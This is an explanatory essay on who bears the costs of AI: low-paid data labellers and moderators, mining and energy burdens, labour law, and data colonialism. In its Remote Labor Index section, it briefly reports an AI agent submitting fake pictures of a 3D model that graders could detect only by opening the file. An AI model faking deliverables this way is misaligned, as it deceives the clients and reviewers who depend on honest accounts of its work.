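# Ghost work, extraction and data colonialism: who bears the costs of AI

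## What it takes to make an AI system, and who these writers are

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that recognises speech, sorts images, writes text or does similar tasks, usually after finding patterns in a very large number of examples. People have to build, power and cool the machines it runs on. People also wrote, photographed or recorded the examples, and often labelled them. Since the late 2010s, some scholars in anthropology, computer science, sociology and media studies have asked who bears the burden of all this and who gains from it. Their common answer is that much of the burden falls on low-paid workers, mining regions and people whose daily lives supply the data, while most of the profit goes to a few technology companies and their owners.

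### One Amazon Echo, from mine to dump

*Anatomy of an AI System* (Crawford and Joler, 2018) is the best-known attempt to trace these burdens for a single product, the Amazon Echo, a small loudspeaker with microphones through which people talk to Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. It consists of an essay and a large diagram showing how the device is made, used and discarded. Kate Crawford studies AI and its politics, and Vladan Joler teaches at the Academy of Arts in Novi Sad, Serbia. They start with an Amazon advertisement in which a woman carrying a sleeping child asks Alexa to turn on the hall lights, then work out what materials, labour and data her request requires.

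Crawford and Joler's diagram begins with mining. Their examples include lithium from the salt flats of Bolivia, rare earth elements from Chinese clay, and tin from the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, where informal miners work from makeshift pontoons and dive to suck ore off the seabed. Mining on Bangka has destroyed farms, forest, fish stocks and reefs, and refining a ton of rare earths leaves about 75,000 litres of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue. Mine owners and traders take the profit. Crawford and Joler cite Amnesty International's finding that people digging cobalt in the Democratic Republic of Congo earned about a dollar a day in dangerous conditions, and that some were children as young as seven.

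Most of this evidence concerns the electronics industry and only indirectly the Echo. The speaker plugs into the wall, so the lithium would go into a separate battery base, and the companies the essay links to the tin are Samsung, Sony, LG and the manufacturer Foxconn.

Traders sell the ore from the mine to smelters and refiners, whose workers handle molten metal, corrosive chemicals and toxic fumes. The metal usually can't be traced back past this point. Smelters melt new ore together with recycled metal, and after that, according to the computer maker Dell, nobody can realistically say where a given gram came from. Intel, which had over 19,000 suppliers in more than 100 countries, took more than four years to understand its supply line well enough to keep Congolese tantalum out of its processors.

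Component makers and assembly plants come next, many of them in China. The problems Crawford and Joler list there include illegal working hours, crowded dormitories and exposure to solvents and toxic metals. A Foxconn assembly worker earns far more than a Congolese miner and far less than the American engineers who design the parts. Sailors then carry the goods on ships that burn very low-grade fuel. More than a third of the world's seafarers are Filipino, and a typical stint at sea lasts nine or ten months.

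In the home, the Echo does little besides listen and send the recording over the internet to a data centre, a building full of networked computers with their own power supply and cooling. Software there turns the speech into text, the text into a command, and the result into a spoken reply. Technicians and network engineers maintain the machines, which consume electricity and water, and Amazon collects the revenue. Outsiders could not tell at the time how much electricity the machines used. The essay quotes a 2017 complaint by Greenpeace that Amazon's cloud business would not publish even basic details of its energy performance.

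Alexa also needs training data, the examples from which an AI system learns patterns. These are recordings of speech for a voice assistant, and photographs that people have matched with descriptions for image software. Data work is the human labour of labelling, checking, writing or filtering the material used to train and run AI systems. Crawford and Joler describe online pieceworkers doing it for fractions of a cent. Amazon runs a marketplace for such tasks, Mechanical Turk, which it set up after its own software failed to find duplicate product pages on its website. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player inside.

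The Echo's owner also does some of the training. Repeating or rewording a question is a sign that the first answer failed, and if the light goes on and she says nothing more, it probably succeeded. She is therefore, in the essay's phrase, a consumer, a resource, a worker and a product all at once. Nobody pays her for this work, though she does get the use of the device.

Opening an Echo to repair it voids the warranty, so a broken one tends to become waste. Parsons (2021), in *Mining More Than Data*, an article for the Computer History Museum in California, gives Ghana and Pakistan as examples of where such waste ends up. Informal workers take some of it apart by hand for metal and plastic, often without masks, and breathe in or touch lead, cadmium and chromium. Dealers buy the recovered parts, and some of the metal returns to a smelter. The pay scale beside the diagram runs up to about 16,000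 dollars a month, with Indian e-waste workers and the Congolese miners at the bottom.

Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, is at the other end. According to the essay, he made an average of 275 million dollars a day in the first five months of 2018. A child in a Congolese mine would need more than 700,000 years to earn what he made in one of those days. The arithmetic is right, but the figure for Bezos comes from an index of net worth, so it mostly reflects a rise in Amazon's share price rather than pay, and the Echo accounted for only a small part of Amazon's value. The gap is enormous however one counts it, but it doesn't measure how the money from one Echo is divided.

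A harder problem is that much of the diagram would apply equally to a clock radio. Any electronic device needs solder, plastic, a factory and a ship, and may end up on a dump. Crawford and Joler partly recognise this, since they name the intake of vast amounts of human-made images, text and video as a key difference between AI and other consumer technology. Mining and smelting can be attributed to AI only to the extent that AI causes companies to build hardware they would not have built otherwise. That extent has very likely grown since 2018. Today's leading systems are large language models, which write text and computer code. People reach them through a phone or laptop they already own, so the extra hardware is now mainly in data centres.

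The whole pattern is often called extraction, which means taking labour, natural resources or data from people and places that get little of the resulting value. Many of the people who do the badly paid work live in the Global South, a loose label for the poorer and formerly colonised countries, mainly in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. China fits the label awkwardly because it supplies rare earths and assembly lines but also has its own technology giants.

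### The writers, and the cost each puts first

Mary Gray is an anthropologist and media scholar. She spent more than a decade at Microsoft Research and, according to her profile at the Berkman Klein Center, Harvard's centre for the study of the internet, has since founded a research organisation called The Resolve Institute. Siddharth Suri trained as a computer scientist and still works at Microsoft Research. According to Paris IAS's *Siddharth Suri*, he came to the subject after running online experiments on Mechanical Turk and becoming curious about the people who took part. Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* (2019) emphasises labour. The book draws on a five-year study of workers in the United States and India, and its title is their name for paid online task work that the users of the resulting service never see.

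Crawford is a professor at the University of Southern California, co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, and exhibits as an artist. The Echo project led her to a broader book, *Atlas of AI* (2021). It covers labour and data too, but she gives more weight to physical resources than the other writers do, and she treats AI as an extractive industry in a nearly literal sense.

Nick Couldry, a sociologist of media and culture at the London School of Economics, and Ulises Mejias, a professor of communication studies at the State University of New York at Oswego, start with data. In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), they proposed the term data colonialism for the thesis that turning human life into data for profit is a new stage of colonialism. They count as data only what flows into an infrastructure that a company runs for profit, so a shopping list in a phone app counts but the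 same list on paper does not. By this account, Europeans and North Americans are among the people who bear the cost, whereas the Echo diagram shows miners at one end and a billionaire at the other. Mejias and Couldry published a second book on the theme, *Data Grab*, in 2024.

Paola Ricaurte, a professor of media and digital culture at Tecnológico de Monterrey in Mexico, is mainly concerned with whose ways of understanding the world get built into AI systems, and who decides. Her 2019 article *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance* builds on the coloniality of power, the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano's term for colonial hierarchies of wealth, race and knowledge that outlast colonial rule. In 2026 she launched an observatory to document the social and environmental effects of data centres in Latin America, according to her own Berkman Klein Center profile.

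Ricaurte made the argument concrete in an interview for the Institute of Network Cultures' *Digital Tribulations 15* (2026). Latin America, she said, takes part in the technology industry mainly at the stages that add little value. It supplies raw materials, assembly, data, knowledge and labour, but owns almost none of the infrastructure, software or products. Her example from Mexico is Coatlicue, a public supercomputer that the government is building in the name of technological sovereignty but that, in her view, still depends on American technology. Higher wages for data workers would not address this problem, because a region could earn more without gaining any say over what the industry produces.

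Several of these writers have worked together or for the same employer. Ricaurte worked with Couldry and Mejias in a group at the Berkman Klein Center, and in 2020 the three founded Tierra Común, a network of academics and activists who want to "decolonise" data. Crawford, Gray and Suri have all worked at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft itself relies on the kind of labour *Ghost Work* describes. Working there may have given them an unusually good view of their subject. But when several of these writers agree, it is partly because they have been talking to each other for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from strangers.

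### Hidden, unfairly borne, neglected

Writers on this subject tend to conflate three claims: that a cost is hidden, that it falls on people who do not benefit, and that it gets too little attention in public debate. Each can be true without the others, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

A cost is hidden if the people who buy or use a product cannot readily find out about it. Intel's four years of detective work are good evidence of a hidden cost, since even the manufacturer did not know about it. Cobalt is different because Amnesty published its findings in 2016, and anyone can now read about child miners in Congo. That has not by itself made the work safer or better paid. Crawford and Joler concede that transparency would not shift the balance of power without real choice and corporate accountability.

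Whether a cost falls on the wrong people depends on who gets what. The Echo's owner may have no idea what happens to her recordings, but she receives a service in exchange, so her case illustrates a hidden cost better than an unfair one. The miner gets a wage and almost certainly no Echo. Even calling the miner's case unfair requires comparing the wage with something, such as the worker's other options, what a decent life costs locally, or the profit that the work makes possible. A job may look acceptable on the first comparison and dreadful on the third. Gray sees some good in online task work. The MacArthur Foundation's *About Mary's Work*, a note on her 2020 fellowship, mentions flexible hours and remote working among its benefits, alongside her ten recommendations for improving the platforms. Ricaurte's standard is stricter, because she asks about ownership and control as well as pay.

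Neglect is the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on whose attention is counted. The Echo diagram has been in more than 100 exhibitions by Crawford's count, and the Museum of Modern Art in New York has it in its permanent collection. But a harm can be famous among curators and book reviewers and still get little attention from legislators or the companies' purchasing departments, and very little money or law.

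People who say that present harms are neglected often mean that they are neglected in favor of existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some researchers prioritize this risk because the harm would be vast and irreversible. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations, so philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord argue that even a fairly small chance of it deserves a great deal of effort now, while people can still lower the odds. Critics reply with the distraction argument, that concern about future AI catastrophe draws attention or resources away from present harms. This is a causal claim, and it could be false even if every cost in the Echo's history were hidden, unfair and ignored.

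## The workers behind automated services

Data work is the burden in the Echo's history most directly attributable to AI, because devices without AI, such as clock radios, don't require people to label pictures. Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* is the best-known account of the people who do this work.

### How a task reaches a worker

Gray and Suri use an Uber ride in Chicago to show how people work behind automated services. Uber makes drivers take selfies to confirm their identity. The driver, whom they call Sam, has just shaved off his beard, so that morning's selfie doesn't match the photo on file and the software flags his account. Neither Sam nor Emily, the passenger who ordered the ride, knows this. The software sends both photos to CrowdFlower, a company that sells access to a crowd of online workers. In Hyderabad, a woman called Ayesha accepts the task at her kitchen table. If she doesn't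 answer before the timer on the page runs out, she earns nothing. She decides that the eyes and dimples match and clicks "okay", which clears Sam's account as he pulls up to the kerb.

Ayesha is paid only if another person reviews her answer and approves it, in which case Uber's payment reaches her within minutes. If the answer fails, she gets nothing for her time and has no real way to complain. According to Gray and Suri, such checks happen about 13,000 times a day, or for one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States. They reconstructed this scene from time spent with Ayesha and workers like her, but never watched such a check themselves.

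An application programming interface (API), a fixed list of instructions that one program will accept from another, connects Uber to Ayesha. Programmers normally use an API to make a computer do something. The one for Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) also lets their code send a task to a person and pay for the answer, so a human judgement looks much like a calculation. The client sees the answer and a worker number such as A16HE9ETNPNONN, but not the worker's name, age, sex or country. The worker sees nothing about the client except a description of the task. When Gray asked people who posted tasks what they knew about their workers, one replied, "Why would I want to know that!?"

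This anonymity also protects some workers. Lakshya, a mechanical engineer in Delhi, lost the use of his legs in an accident and spent at least a year failing to find an ordinary job. He then worked almost 200 hours in a month on Microsoft's task platform, where no client could see his disability. Gray and Suri want companies to disclose that people are involved in a service, which would not require identifying them.

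### What five years of research found

Gray and Suri began their five-year study in 2013, when few researchers were asking about the workers at all. The United States and India had the largest pools of on-demand labour, and the team recruited from four platforms:

- MTurk, the open marketplace that set the norms for the others
- the Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS), which Microsoft built for its own use
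- LeadGenius, a start-up that helps companies find sales leads
- Amara, a non-profit site for captions and translations

The team carried out more than 200 interviews and dozens of behavioural experiments, and collected tens of thousands of survey responses. They included LeadGenius and Amara partly to show that a company can design better conditions, so the four together probably make the industry look better than it is.

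On every platform, a small core of people did most of the work. Gray and Suri's rule of thumb is that 20 percent of workers do 80 percent of it, though the exact split varies. A somewhat larger group works a few hours when it suits them, and most people who sign up try a task or two and may never return. Justin, a stay-at-home father who labelled pictures of sofas, left MTurk within a month and called it exploitative. He was still useful to the platform, because every open account makes the available workforce look bigger to clients.

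Joan is one of the core workers. She lives in Houston, where she looks after her 81-year-old mother, and judges whether pictors flagged by social media users are obscene. After years of practice, she makes about 40 dollars in a ten-hour day, or four dollars an hour, a little over half the federal minimum wage. She is one of Gray and Suri's main examples, and she earns less per hour than entry-level service jobs pay. They write elsewhere that experienced workers can match that pay, and some may. Similar work can be worth much more relative to local incomes in southern India. Kumuda earned about 350 dollars a month there, mostly from MTurk, which was more than her husband made as a repairman and more than anyone else in her town made.

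Gray and Suri used 1,729 surveys for their chapter on motives. Between 46 and 71 percent of workers, depending on the platform, said money was their main reason for doing the work. The rest put self-improvement (such as learning a skill) or self-determination (such as being their own boss) first. Workers outside the United States were less likely to put money first. Gray and Suri think this is because an Indian with a computer, an internet connection and good English is probably fairly secure already.

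These percentages need some care because surveys of people on a platform tend to miss those who gave up, as Justin did. Asking for a worker's main reason also hides how much the money matters to those who put another reason first. In a 2016 Pew Research Center survey that the book cites, about half of American on-demand workers called the income essential or important.

Nobody knows how many people do this work. The book's figure of 20 million, also from Pew, is the number of American adults who had earned money in the previous year from any on-demand platform work, including driving and deliveries. Gray and Suri at one point call this the number of people in ghost work, which is too high if the term means hidden online tasks. The JPMorgan Chase Institute counted 10.7 million American adults who had done a platform job at least once in 2015–16. The Economic Policy Institute estimated 1.25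 to 2.5 million, but it extrapolated from Uber drivers.

Global estimates are no more certain. The World Bank put the number of platform workers in 2023 at between 154 million and 435 million, according to WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) gives only the upper figure.

### Why people choose it, and whether that settles anything

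Gray and Suri call ghost work plan C. Plan A is a salaried career, which has become scarce. Plan B is a job in a shop or restaurant, where pay is low and hours often change at short notice. A worker on the minimum wage in Alabama would need to work 81 hours a week to rent a two-bedroom flat. Compared with such a job, ghost work at home can be a sensible choice even at a bad hourly rate, particularly for someone caring for a parent or small children.

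Some of the people Gray and Suri met had better options than others. Carmela, a choreographer in Chicago, could earn more by promoting brands at events, but preferred to caption videos for Amara because she could do it while travelling. Asra has an engineering degree from Australia and lives in a well-off Hyderabad household that expects her to stay at home. She said she worked for money, and added that the work let her buy gifts for her family and be part of something. Gray and Suri consider it valid both to celebrate this arrangement as a way into paid work for women and to object that it leaves them with all the housework as well.

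The workers' reasons for doing this work are good evidence that they aren't dupes, but weaker evidence that they aren't exploited, because a person can be right to accept an offer and still get too little of the value she produces. Clients on these platforms set the price and can usually find somebody willing to do the task for less, which lowers pay for everyone. In a 2019 review of the book for the law journal Jotwell, Matt Bodie stresses the unpaid hours that workers spend looking for tasks, checking out clients and training themselves. Gray and Suri come close to conceding the point when they write that people put up with ghost work more because their alternatives are poor than because the work is good.

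They therefore want platforms to let workers communicate, collaborate, and take their ratings and work history elsewhere. They propose a "good work code" for platforms and clients, as well as unions or similar bodies to match workers with jobs and handle pay disputes. They also propose a safety net of public benefits or a universal basic income, and a legal definition of employment that no longer centres on full-time jobs. Bodie found them frustratingly vague about the new definition. This is a serious gap because in most countries a worker's legal status determines whether the minimum wage applies to her.

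### Does the last mile ever end?

Gray and Suri argue that the desire to eliminate human labour always creates new tasks for humans, which they call the paradox of automation's last mile. By the last mile they mean the gap that remains wherever software still falls short of human ability. Workers help to close it by labelling examples until the software can manage alone. Companies then try the software on something harder, it fails in new ways, and they hire people to deal with the failures. Gray and Suri give the example of content moderation, where social media companies built filters to remove offensive material but people like Joan still had to handle the difficult cases.

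Gray and Suri also make the more cautious claim that we can't be sure the last mile will ever be completed. That is hard to dispute but predicts very little. We can't tell from either version how many people the new tasks will employ, what they will pay or who will get them. The paradox would still hold if a labeller in Nairobi lost her job to software and a radiologist in Boston gained one checking it.

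Badly paid data work certainly continues. In Kenya it often pays a few dollars a day, according to Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*. Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day there annotating pornography frame by frame for a data-labelling company. He then took a second job as the human behind AI sex chatbots, switching between personas on an algorithm's instructions. After some months he developed insomnia, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and sexual problems, and Koebler reports the same of other labellers. Asia now campaigns on the issue, and his testimony can't establish how common the damage is. But former moderators have made similar claims in several lawsuits, and it would be surprising if months of such material did no harm.

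At the other end of the market, AI companies now look for lawyers, doctors and programmers to write and grade difficult examples, and pay them far more than people who tag pictures. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that Elon Musk's xAI had laid off about 500 general annotators and announced that it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold. The paradox fits this shift well, but few of the annotators can move into work that requires a doctor's training.

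Some job losses in the industry have causes other than automation. On 16 April 2026 Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco, announced that it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi. Sama said this was because Meta, the owner of Facebook, had ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Meta might have moved the work to another contractor, automated it or dropped it, and AI would have replaced the workers only in the second case.

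*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer view of how fast the gap is closing by measuring how much paid freelance work AI agents can do from start to finish. The test consists of 240 real projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, including architectural designs, video animation and data analysis, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report on the index by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Half of the projects took a human professional more than 11.5 hours. Reviewers compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version.

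In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1 percent, helped by a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Few of these projects resemble Ayesha's task. They are closer to the larger pieces of white-collar work that Gray and Suri expected companies to break off and send to platforms. The agents' success rate rose from one project in 40 to about two in five within 13 months, much faster than readers would expect from Gray and Suri's book, which dismisses talk of robots ending work. But the agents still fail on most of the projects. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models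 on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

The index also needs the kind of labour that the paradox predicts, because people still do the grading. When its makers tried AI graders, the graders were too inaccurate to replace them, overrating GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one project GPT-5.5 had submitted fake pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could discover only by opening the model.

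If "always" is meant literally, a single counterexample disproves the claim, and the board game go may be one. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero learned it by playing against itself, without studying human games. Gray and Suri reply that go has fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most work. A fairer test would be the total hours people spend labelling, grading, correcting and supervising AI. If those hours fell for several years while the use of AI kept growing, and fell for experts as well as for cheap labour, the paradox would be wrong in any sense that matters to workers. Layoff notices are a poor substitute for this count because they record the losses at one firm but not the hiring at another. Without a count, a defender of the paradox can point to any task that people still do, and no evidence could refute it.

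### Unions, courts and a treaty

Gray and Suri thought that ghost workers would struggle to organise, since they share no workplace, hours or professional identity. Organising was easier for Kenya's moderators because many worked in the same offices. In May 2023 more than 150 people who moderated content for Meta, ByteDance and OpenAI founded the African Content Moderators Union. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions* describes it as the first union of its kind on the continent. Asia is now secretary general of a separate group, the Data Labelers Association, which held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026. The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements.

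Two lawsuits test whether Meta is responsible for workers hired by a contractor. Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook content for Sama in Nairobi, brought the first in May 2022. He alleges human trafficking, irregular pay, union busting and inadequate psychological support. The trafficking claim is partly that job advertisements misled applicants about the nature of the work. Sama called the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

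In March 2023 another 183 moderators sued over their dismissal, after Meta decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran. They say Meta told its next contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. In both cases Meta argued that it is not based in Kenya and did not employ the moderators. A judge in the second case held that Meta was their "true employer", partly because they did the work on Facebook's software. The software here helped to connect the workers to the client, unlike in Ayesha's case, where it hides her from the client.

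The moderators have won most of the preliminary arguments but very little else. The labour court ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care in June 2023, mediation failed later that year, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed both cases to go to trial. They were still going on in March 2026, according to an overview by Nothias, a researcher at New York University, who thinks Meta has used procedure to stall. After the first suits, 30 former moderators filed another claim against Meta and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

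*Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights group, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The Kenyan government may not support these demands. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has effectively sided with Meta. There is no evidence that the lawsuits drove Meta to end its contracts with Sama, but a client that can leave so easily is in a strong position.

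An international agreement could make it harder for companies to escape regulation by moving to another country. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency where governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted its first treaty on platform work. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch notes that the treaty covers online tasks such as data labelling and content moderation as well as driving and delivery. Most of it applies to the self-employed.

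Ayesha would gain something from the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026), which requires platforms to explain significant automated decisions that harm a worker and to review an automated refusal to pay any amount due to her. A platform could still argue that it owes nothing for an answer that failed the check. The Convention guarantees the minimum wage only to employees, and governments are only asked to consider extending it to others, so Joan's four dollars an hour could remain lawful.

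Workers may also withdraw from a situation that they reasonably believe puts their life or health in imminent and serious danger. De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, thinks this should protect online workers from harmful content. De Stefano is a labour lawyer who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. A court might well read "imminent" more narrowly. It is also unclear whether a firm like Sama, with staff in an office, counts as a digital labour platform. Where platforms use subcontractors, governments must decide what each company is responsible for.

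The Convention binds only countries that ratify it and comes into force a year after the second ratification, so it can't take effect before June 2027. Negotiators ran out of time for the detailed guidance meant to accompany it. The United States voted against it. In its briefing *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers*, the law firm Littler considers American ratification unlikely but expects dozens of other countries to ratify. If India ratified, Ayesha would have rights under the treaty that Joan lacked.

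## Minerals, energy and data as things taken

Labour law can help people who do paid work on AI systems, but it does little for people who live beside a mine or data centre, or whose messages and photographs become training data. The first chapter of Crawford's *Atlas of AI* is about the mines and data centres, while Couldry, Mejias and Ricaurte deal mainly with the data.

### A lithium mine in Nevada

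Crawford begins her case in Silver Peak, a tiny Nevada town that had the only working lithium mine in the United States when she visited. The operator pumps salty water from under the valley into open ponds, where the desert sun evaporates enough of the water to make the lithium worth processing. Manufacturers use the lithium in rechargeable batteries for phones, laptops, cars and the backup supplies that keep data centres running during power cuts.

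Crawford connects the mine to San Francisco, which grew rich in the nineteenth century on gold and silver from the same part of the country. Investors in the city took the profits and left the mining districts with ruined land. Crawford thinks the technology companies around San Francisco are repeating this. Computing depends on minerals that took billions of years to form and that end up in devices people throw away after a few years, though the companies present it as a weightless "cloud". She concludes that AI is an extractive industry that depends on minerals, energy, cheap labour and data, and that its prices leave out most of the damage.

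AI needs mines and power stations, as do many other fields, including dentistry. As with the Echo, the important questions are how much of the extraction would not happen without AI and whether the people near it get much in return.

### Small prompts, large buildings

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental advisory body, publishes the most widely used global estimates. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7 percent of the 28,200 TWh used worldwide that year, a total given in Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*. Much of the data centres' electricity went to uses other than AI, such as email, films and bank records. But AI-focused data centres used 50 percent more electricity than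 the year before, compared with 17 percent more for data centres as a whole.

In November 2026 the IEA forecast that data centres would use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It expects their carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70 percent (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). Natural gas will probably supply about 60 percent of the electricity for data centres in the United States, and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China. On these figures, data centres account for less than a tenth of the expected growth in world electricity use, and the rest comes from factories, electric cars, air conditioning and other uses.

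A single text prompt uses little electricity or water. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant took 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a television uses in nine seconds, and 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. These figures include cooling and idle machines but exclude training the model and the water that power stations use. Google has an interest in reporting low numbers, but the IEA also finds that simple prompts use little electricity. It estimates that answering every conventional web search in the world with a simple AI query would take less than 4 TWh a year.

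If a billion people each sent ten prompts a day, at Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt, they would use 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, or 0.88 TWh a year. That is less than 0.2% of what data centres used in 2025, and less than one kilowatt-hour a year per person. The prompts would also use 2.6 million litres of water a day, roughly the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. A person who gave up chatbots would therefore save almost no energy or water.

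The same prompts matter more to people who live near the data centers. If one site answered all of them, it would draw 100 megawatts continuously, about as much as 80,000 American homes, and use a swimming pool of water a day, which is a lot for a small desert town.

Simple prompts also use the least energy of anything people do with AI. According to the IEA, making a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much. If just one prompt in a hundred took a thousand times as much energy, the yearly total in this example would rise elevenfold, to 9.6 TWh, and the constant load to about 1,100 megawatts. Heavier uses like these can keep total consumption growing even though the energy needed for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year.

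ERRA's *IEA Report*, a summary by an association of energy regulators, notes that data centres are getting larger and tend to cluster, often around cities. In Ireland they used 22 percent of all metered electricity in 2024, according to the national statistics office. A cluster may need new power lines and power stations, which other customers can end up paying for. The IEA stresses that this isn't inevitable. Where a grid has spare capacity, a big, steady customer can even lower prices, and governments decide how to divide the cost of upgrades.

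The electricity figures therefore support Crawford's claims about local burdens much better than her claims about global ones. They also complicate her account of where the burdens fall, since many of the people living beside the largest data centres are Irish or American. These people may well use AI, but they benefit from it no more than people far away who have no turbine near their homes.

### Who is the lithium for?

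The mineral figures support Crawford less well. The Oregon Group's *AI data centers to drive 2% of global copper demand by 2030* reports the IEA's 2025 estimates of the minerals that data centre growth will require in 2030. As shares of total world demand in 2024, the estimates are 2 percent for copper, 2 percent for silicon, 3 percent for rare earths and 11 percent for gallium, a metal used in chips and power electronics.

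Data centres matter more to demand for gallium than for any other mineral. The supply is fragile because China does 95 percent of the refining, according to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025). But the IEA also notes that refiners get most of their gallium as a by-product of aluminium and zinc, so more demand may lead to more refining without many new mines. Gallium is therefore a poor example of mining driven by AI.

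Lithium is a poor example too. AI data centres do need batteries, because their power use can swing by more than half of capacity within a second, and the IEA thinks they could have 20 to 25 gigawatts of battery storage by 2030. If those batteries could run for four hours, they would hold at most 100 gigawatt-hours. World demand for batteries in 2025 alone was more than 1,500 gigawatt-hours, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Electric vehicles, energy storage and power grids are driving the growth in demand for these minerals, and Silver Peak would go on producing lithium even if every AI company closed. Crawford knows that cars matter here, since she writes at some length about Tesla's demand for lithium.

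She could reply that sharing a supply chain with carmakers doesn't excuse anybody. A company that buys 2 percent of the copper bears some responsibility for how miners produce that 2 percent. The mining journalist Langford reports that AI has also added to a short-term squeeze on copper. The big technology companies can afford to be choosy about the copper they buy. According to the IEA, five of them now invest more each year than the whole world invests in oil and gas production.

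This is a good argument for making AI companies clean up their supply chains, but it doesn't show that AI is an extractive industry like coal mining. AI companies buy from extractive industries, as carmakers and hospitals do, and they still buy a fairly small share of most minerals. Their electricity demand is easier to attribute to them and is growing much faster than that of most other users.

AI may also offset some of the energy it uses. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save over 13 exajoules a year by 2035 if companies adopted them widely, more than three times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. These savings are only potential, and they would go to factory owners rather than to people living near data centres.

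### Data as a new land grab

Mining leaves a hole in the ground, but a company can take data without its owner noticing. In *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias compare website terms of service with the *Requerimiento*, a declaration that Spanish conquistadors read aloud in Spanish to people who could not understand it. The conquistadors used it to claim authority over the land for the Spanish crown and to threaten war on anyone who refused to submit. Hardly anyone understands terms of service either, and clicking "agree" gives a company a claim on a record of the user's friendships, movements and purchases.

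The geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues had already used "data colonialism" as a metaphor in 2016. Couldry and Mejias mean it literally. In *The decolonial turn in data and technology research* (2021), they call the taking of data a new appropriation of resources "on a par with the landgrab" that began historical colonialism. They think it can happen wherever people live, though it does most harm where the effects of an older colonialism persist. They see China and the West as the two centres of this new order.

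The data colonialism thesis draws on historians such as Sven Beckert, who argues that slavery and colonial plunder were central to the rise of industrial capitalism. Nobody who watched Spain and Portugal seize land in the Americas could have foreseen the cotton mill, and the seizure of data may likewise be preparing an economy that nobody can yet describe. This argument puts most of the thesis's predictions decades away, so no evidence can test them yet.

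Land and data also differ in an important way. A family driven off its farm no longer has the farm, but a woman whose phone reports her location still knows where she has been. She may lose some control over what others do to her with that information, such as raising her insurance premium or turning down her loan. Couldry and Mejias stress that data is a means of governing people as well as of making money from them. That seems to me the better half of their case, but it makes the harm depend on how somebody uses the data, whereas taking a farm is a harm in itself.

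### Ricaurte's model

Ricaurte accepts much of this but starts from knowledge. The colonial hierarchies that Quijano described include the habit of treating European ways of knowing as simply rational, which outlasted Spanish and Portuguese rule in Latin America. In *Data Epistemologies, The Coloniality of Power, and Resistance*, which has also appeared in Portuguese as *Epistemologias de dados, colonialidade do poder e resistência*, Ricaurte argues that faith in big data is the latest form of this habit. She identifies three assumptions behind it and thinks all of them are wrong or at least unproven:

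- Data reflects reality.
- Analysing data produces the most valuable and accurate knowledge.
- People can use the results to make better decisions about the world.

Her example is the killing of women in Mexico. In January 2018 the official count of femicides was 1,500. María Salguero, a geophysicist who checked press reports every day and mapped the cases, had more than 3,800. Her map left out any death the press had missed. But anyone who treated the government's data as complete would have overlooked more than half of the killings Salguero found.

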